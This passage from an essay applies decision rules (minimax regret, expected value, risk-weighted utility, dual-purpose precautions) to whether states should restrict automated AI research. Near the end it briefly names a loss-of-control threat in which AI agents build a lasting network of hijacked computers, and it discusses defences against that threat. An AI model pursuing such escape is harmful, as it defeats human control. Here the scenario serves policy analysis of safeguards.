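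Under minimax regret, an option nobody should choose can affect the choice among the others, a well-known fault that the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose verification has failed and officials also consider a crash programme of automation. If automation is safe, the programme scores 95 when rivals race, but only 20 when they would have held back, because it provokes them. If automation is dangerous, it scores 0. Its largest regret is 80, so officials following the rule reject it. But the programme raises the best available result in the second column from 90 to 95, which increases the largest regret for restricting to 75. The largest regret for continuing is still 70, so officials now choose to continue, only because they considered a plan they rejected.

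### Expected values in the example table

If all four columns are equally likely, the expected values are 47.5 for continuing, 40 for restricting alone and 55 for conditional restriction. Equal weights imply a 50% chance that automation is dangerous, which many forecasters would reject. A more useful calculation is how likely danger must be before restriction becomes the better choice.

Let *p* be the probability of danger, and suppose rivals have a 50% chance of matching restraint, whether or not automation is dangerous. The expected values are then:

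- Continue: 95 × (1 − *p*)
- Restrict alone: 45 × (1 − *p*) + 35 × *p*
- Restrict conditionally: 75 × (1 − *p*) + 35 × *p*

Conditional restriction beats continuing once *p* passes about 36%, and restricting alone beats continuing once *p* passes about 59%. If there is only a 10% chance that rivals match the restriction, these thresholds rise to about 63% and 90%, because restriction then rarely prevents loss of control.

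The thresholds also depend on the values assigned to the outcomes. If loss of control scored −200 instead of 0, the 36% threshold would fall to about 13%. This is why some writers, including Chisholm and Clarke, think expected value already includes precaution when probabilities are known.

Expected value can also favour a temporary precaution when *p* is below the threshold for a lasting one. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that people who expect to learn more should attach extra value to keeping their options open. Suppose rivals would match restraint, and a short pause lowers the payoff by 5 points but reveals whether automation is dangerous. The state then gets 95 by continuing if automation is safe, or 65 by restricting if it is dangerous. If *p* is 20%, the expected value of pausing is 89, compared with 80 for continuing and 70 for restricting immediately.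 Pausing beats continuing whenever *p* is above about 7%. If the pause revealed nothing, the state would lose 5 points for no benefit, and a state that lost its lead during the pause might not be able to regain it.

### Bognar's redundancy argument and the tuxedo fallacy

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?* (2011), the philosopher Greg Bognar challenged Gardiner's use of maximin. According to the encyclopedia, Bognar compared the Rawlsian core principle with a simple alternative, which treats outcomes as equally likely when there is too little information to assign probabilities and then maximises expected value. Bognar concluded that the two give the same answers where Rawls's conditions hold. For example, if rivals are certain to match restraint, and safety and danger are treated as equally likely, restricting is worth 70 and continuing is worth 50,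 so both rules favour restriction. The alternative also works where Rawls's conditions fail, which would make the Rawlsian principle redundant. Bognar thought that prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, could capture the precautionary approach.

The encyclopedia answers Bognar with an idea from Hansson (2005). *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* described a "tuxedo syndrome", later called the tuxedo fallacy, in which analysts treat decisions about technology as if they were playing roulette in a casino. Hansson thinks such decisions are more like entering an unexplored jungle. The explorer knows about tigers and snakes but not how likely they are to attack, and may meet dangerous species that nobody has discovered. Analysts who put a number on everything may wrongly believe they know the risks.

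The lake example shows how arbitrary equal probabilities can be. If each scientific opinion has a one-third chance of being right, doing nothing is better, with an expected value of −8 compared with −9 for adding iron. But two of the opinions agree that iron won't affect whether the lake survives. If an analyst groups those two together and gives the group a 50% chance, the values swap and adding iron is better. Similarly, an AI official who divided "safe" into three cases but left "dangerous" as one would cut the chance of danger from 50% to 25% without learning anything. If there is a 50% chance that rivals match, this cut would change the recommendation from conditional restriction to continuing.

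Hansson also warns against assuming that dangers are independent. If each of two safety valves has a 1-in-500 chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail seems to be 1 in 250,000. But poor maintenance could disable both. The thresholds for AI rest on a similar assumption, that danger and rivals' behaviour are unrelated. Suppose automation has a 40% chance of being dangerous and rivals have a 50% chance of matching restraint:

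- If the two are independent, conditional restriction wins narrowly, by 59 to 57.
- If signs of danger make rivals more cautious, they might match in 80% of dangerous cases and 30% of safe ones. Conditional restriction then wins by 69 to 56.
- If racing is what makes automation dangerous, rivals might match in 20% of dangerous cases and 70% of safe ones. Continuing then wins by 58 to 49.

The tuxedo fallacy is a strong objection to relying on a single set of probabilities, but a weaker one to calculating thresholds, which officials can use to see which disagreements affect the decision without having to settle them. The encyclopedia also points out that ordinary risk management allows precaution but does not require it, so officials may still need a principle that obliges them to act.

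Hansson offers informal tests for dangers that nobody has listed and that no decision table can therefore include. One test is whether one option is much more uncertain than the other. Building a new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to nuclear war, but so might deciding not to build it. Replacing the common earthworm with a genetically altered species is much more uncertain than leaving it alone. Automating AI research is more like replacing the earthworm than building the bridge, although a halt enforced by several governments would also be new.

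### Extra weight for bad outcomes

A state can give bad outcomes extra weight and still consider the others, which maximin ignores. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) lists runaway AI among the dangers whose probability is hard to quantify, and calls maximin "a blunt tool" when precaution is very expensive. One alternative it discusses is a weighted average of an option's expected values under the most pessimistic and the most optimistic credible probabilities.

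Suppose credible estimates of danger range from 5% to 60%, and rivals have a 50% chance of matching. Continuing is worth about 90 on the optimistic estimate and 38 on the pessimistic one, while conditional restriction is worth 73 and 51. Restriction is the better choice if the state gives the pessimistic estimate more than about 57% of the weight. The method doesn't determine what weight to use, but it requires officials to state the weight they choose.

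Farber's method is for people who don't know the probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that giving extra weight to bad outcomes can be reasonable even for people who do. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), puts an option's outcomes in order from worst to best, with values *u*₁ to *u*ₙ:

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

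Here *P*₂ is the probability of getting at least the second-worst outcome, and so on up to *P*ₙ, the probability of the best one. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by the risk function *r* applied to the probability of doing at least that well. If *r* leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might square the probabilities, which shrinks small chances of a great success much more than large chances of a modest one. If *r* turns every probability below 100% into zero, only the worst outcome counts, so the rule becomes maximin.

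In one of Buchak's examples, a student chooses between a 10% chance of a musical career worth 10 and a 99% chance of a legal career worth 1, with failure worth 0. Music has a slightly higher expected value, at 1 compared with 0.99. Squaring the probabilities reduces the value of music to 0.1 and that of law only to 0.98, so law then has a much higher value.

The same calculation can change the choice about AI. Suppose the chance of danger is 30% and rivals have a 50% chance of matching. Continuing has the higher expected value, at 66.5 compared with 63 for conditional restriction. It has a 70% chance of scoring at least 90 and a 35% chance of scoring 100. Squaring these chances gives 49% and 12.25%, so its risk-weighted value is 0.49 × 90 + 0.1225 × 10, or about 45. Conditional restriction has an 85% chance of scoring at least 70 and a 35% chance of scoring 80, so its risk-weighted value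 is higher, at about 52. The next table shows how likely danger must be before each kind of restriction beats continuing.

| Chance that rivals match | Conditional, expected value | Conditional, squared | Alone, expected value | Alone, squared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 30% | 16% | 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 36% | 21% | 59% | 49% |
| 10% | 63% | 45% | 90% | 88% |

Risk aversion makes a large difference when rivals are likely to cooperate, but it barely helps the case for restricting alone when they will probably race.

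Squaring the probabilities is only one degree of caution. Cubing them would lower the 21% threshold to about 15%. Buchak accepts that many attitudes to risk are reasonable, but argues that someone who chooses for other people without knowing their attitudes should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For climate policy, this means accepting large costs to protect future people even from a fairly small risk of disaster.

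Buchak's argument applies well to permanent loss of control, which would also affect people who cannot be consulted. It applies less clearly to patients with a fatal illness, because officials can ask them what they want, and some may reasonably prefer a gamble on faster research to a delay they will not survive. A rival's permanent dominance would also affect future people, so the argument supports caution about that danger too.

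*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance of this kind is a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities. Better forecasts could remove the reason for precaution if it rests only on not knowing the probabilities, whereas a risk-avoidant state could agree with every forecast and still restrict automation at a level of danger where expected value favours continuing.

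### Measures worth taking in either case

Some precautions are useful even if the danger never appears. Chisholm and Clarke recommended "dual-purpose" policies, such as measures against climate change that also reduce local environmental problems. Harry Clarke gives the example of planting trees, which helps wildlife survive a changing climate and also protects farmland from salt. If a precaution brings a side benefit *B* whether or not the danger appears, its net cost is *C* − *B*, and minimax regret favours it whenever *L* is more than twice that amount.

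Minimax regret can undervalue such measures if the side benefit arrives only when there is no catastrophe. Suppose a state can choose between two safeguards against a very large loss, either of which might fail. A narrow one costs 2, and a dual-purpose one costs 3 but brings a benefit of 2.5 if automation is safe. Their largest regrets are 2 and 3, so the rule selects the narrow safeguard. Yet the dual-purpose safeguard has a net cost of only 0.5 if automation is safe, and expected value favours it whenever the chance of safety is above 40%.

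In *Beneficial Precaution* (2020), the legal scholar Edward Rubin applied a similar idea to the singularity, which Rubin defines as the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. Experts disagreed about whether it was imminent or science fiction, and policymakers could not judge the technical dispute. Rubin advised them to choose measures that would soften the crisis if it came and would also bring immediate benefits or do only minor harm. Renewable energy and mass transit could have been such measures while experts disagreed about climate change. For the singularity, Rubin proposed retraining unemployed workers for service jobs, more money for the arts, and education that prepares people for leisure as well as work.

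Rubin was mainly worried about mass unemployment and the collapse of democracy that might follow. The proposals would do little to prevent loss of control, because retraining workers does not help stop a swarm of AI agents. But the same strategy suggests other measures. Hospitals and power companies could fix weaknesses in their software and practise working without their networks. This would protect them from ordinary criminals now and make it harder for agents to build the lasting network of hijacked computers that Amodei fears. Better protection of model weights would guard against both commercial theft and theft by a rival state.

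These measures don't depend on rivals' restraint, so they could help even in the example table's last column, where neither kind of restriction prevents loss of control. Nobody knows how much they would help against systems far more capable than today's. They also do little to slow AI research, so a state that adopted all of them would still have to decide whether to cap that research.
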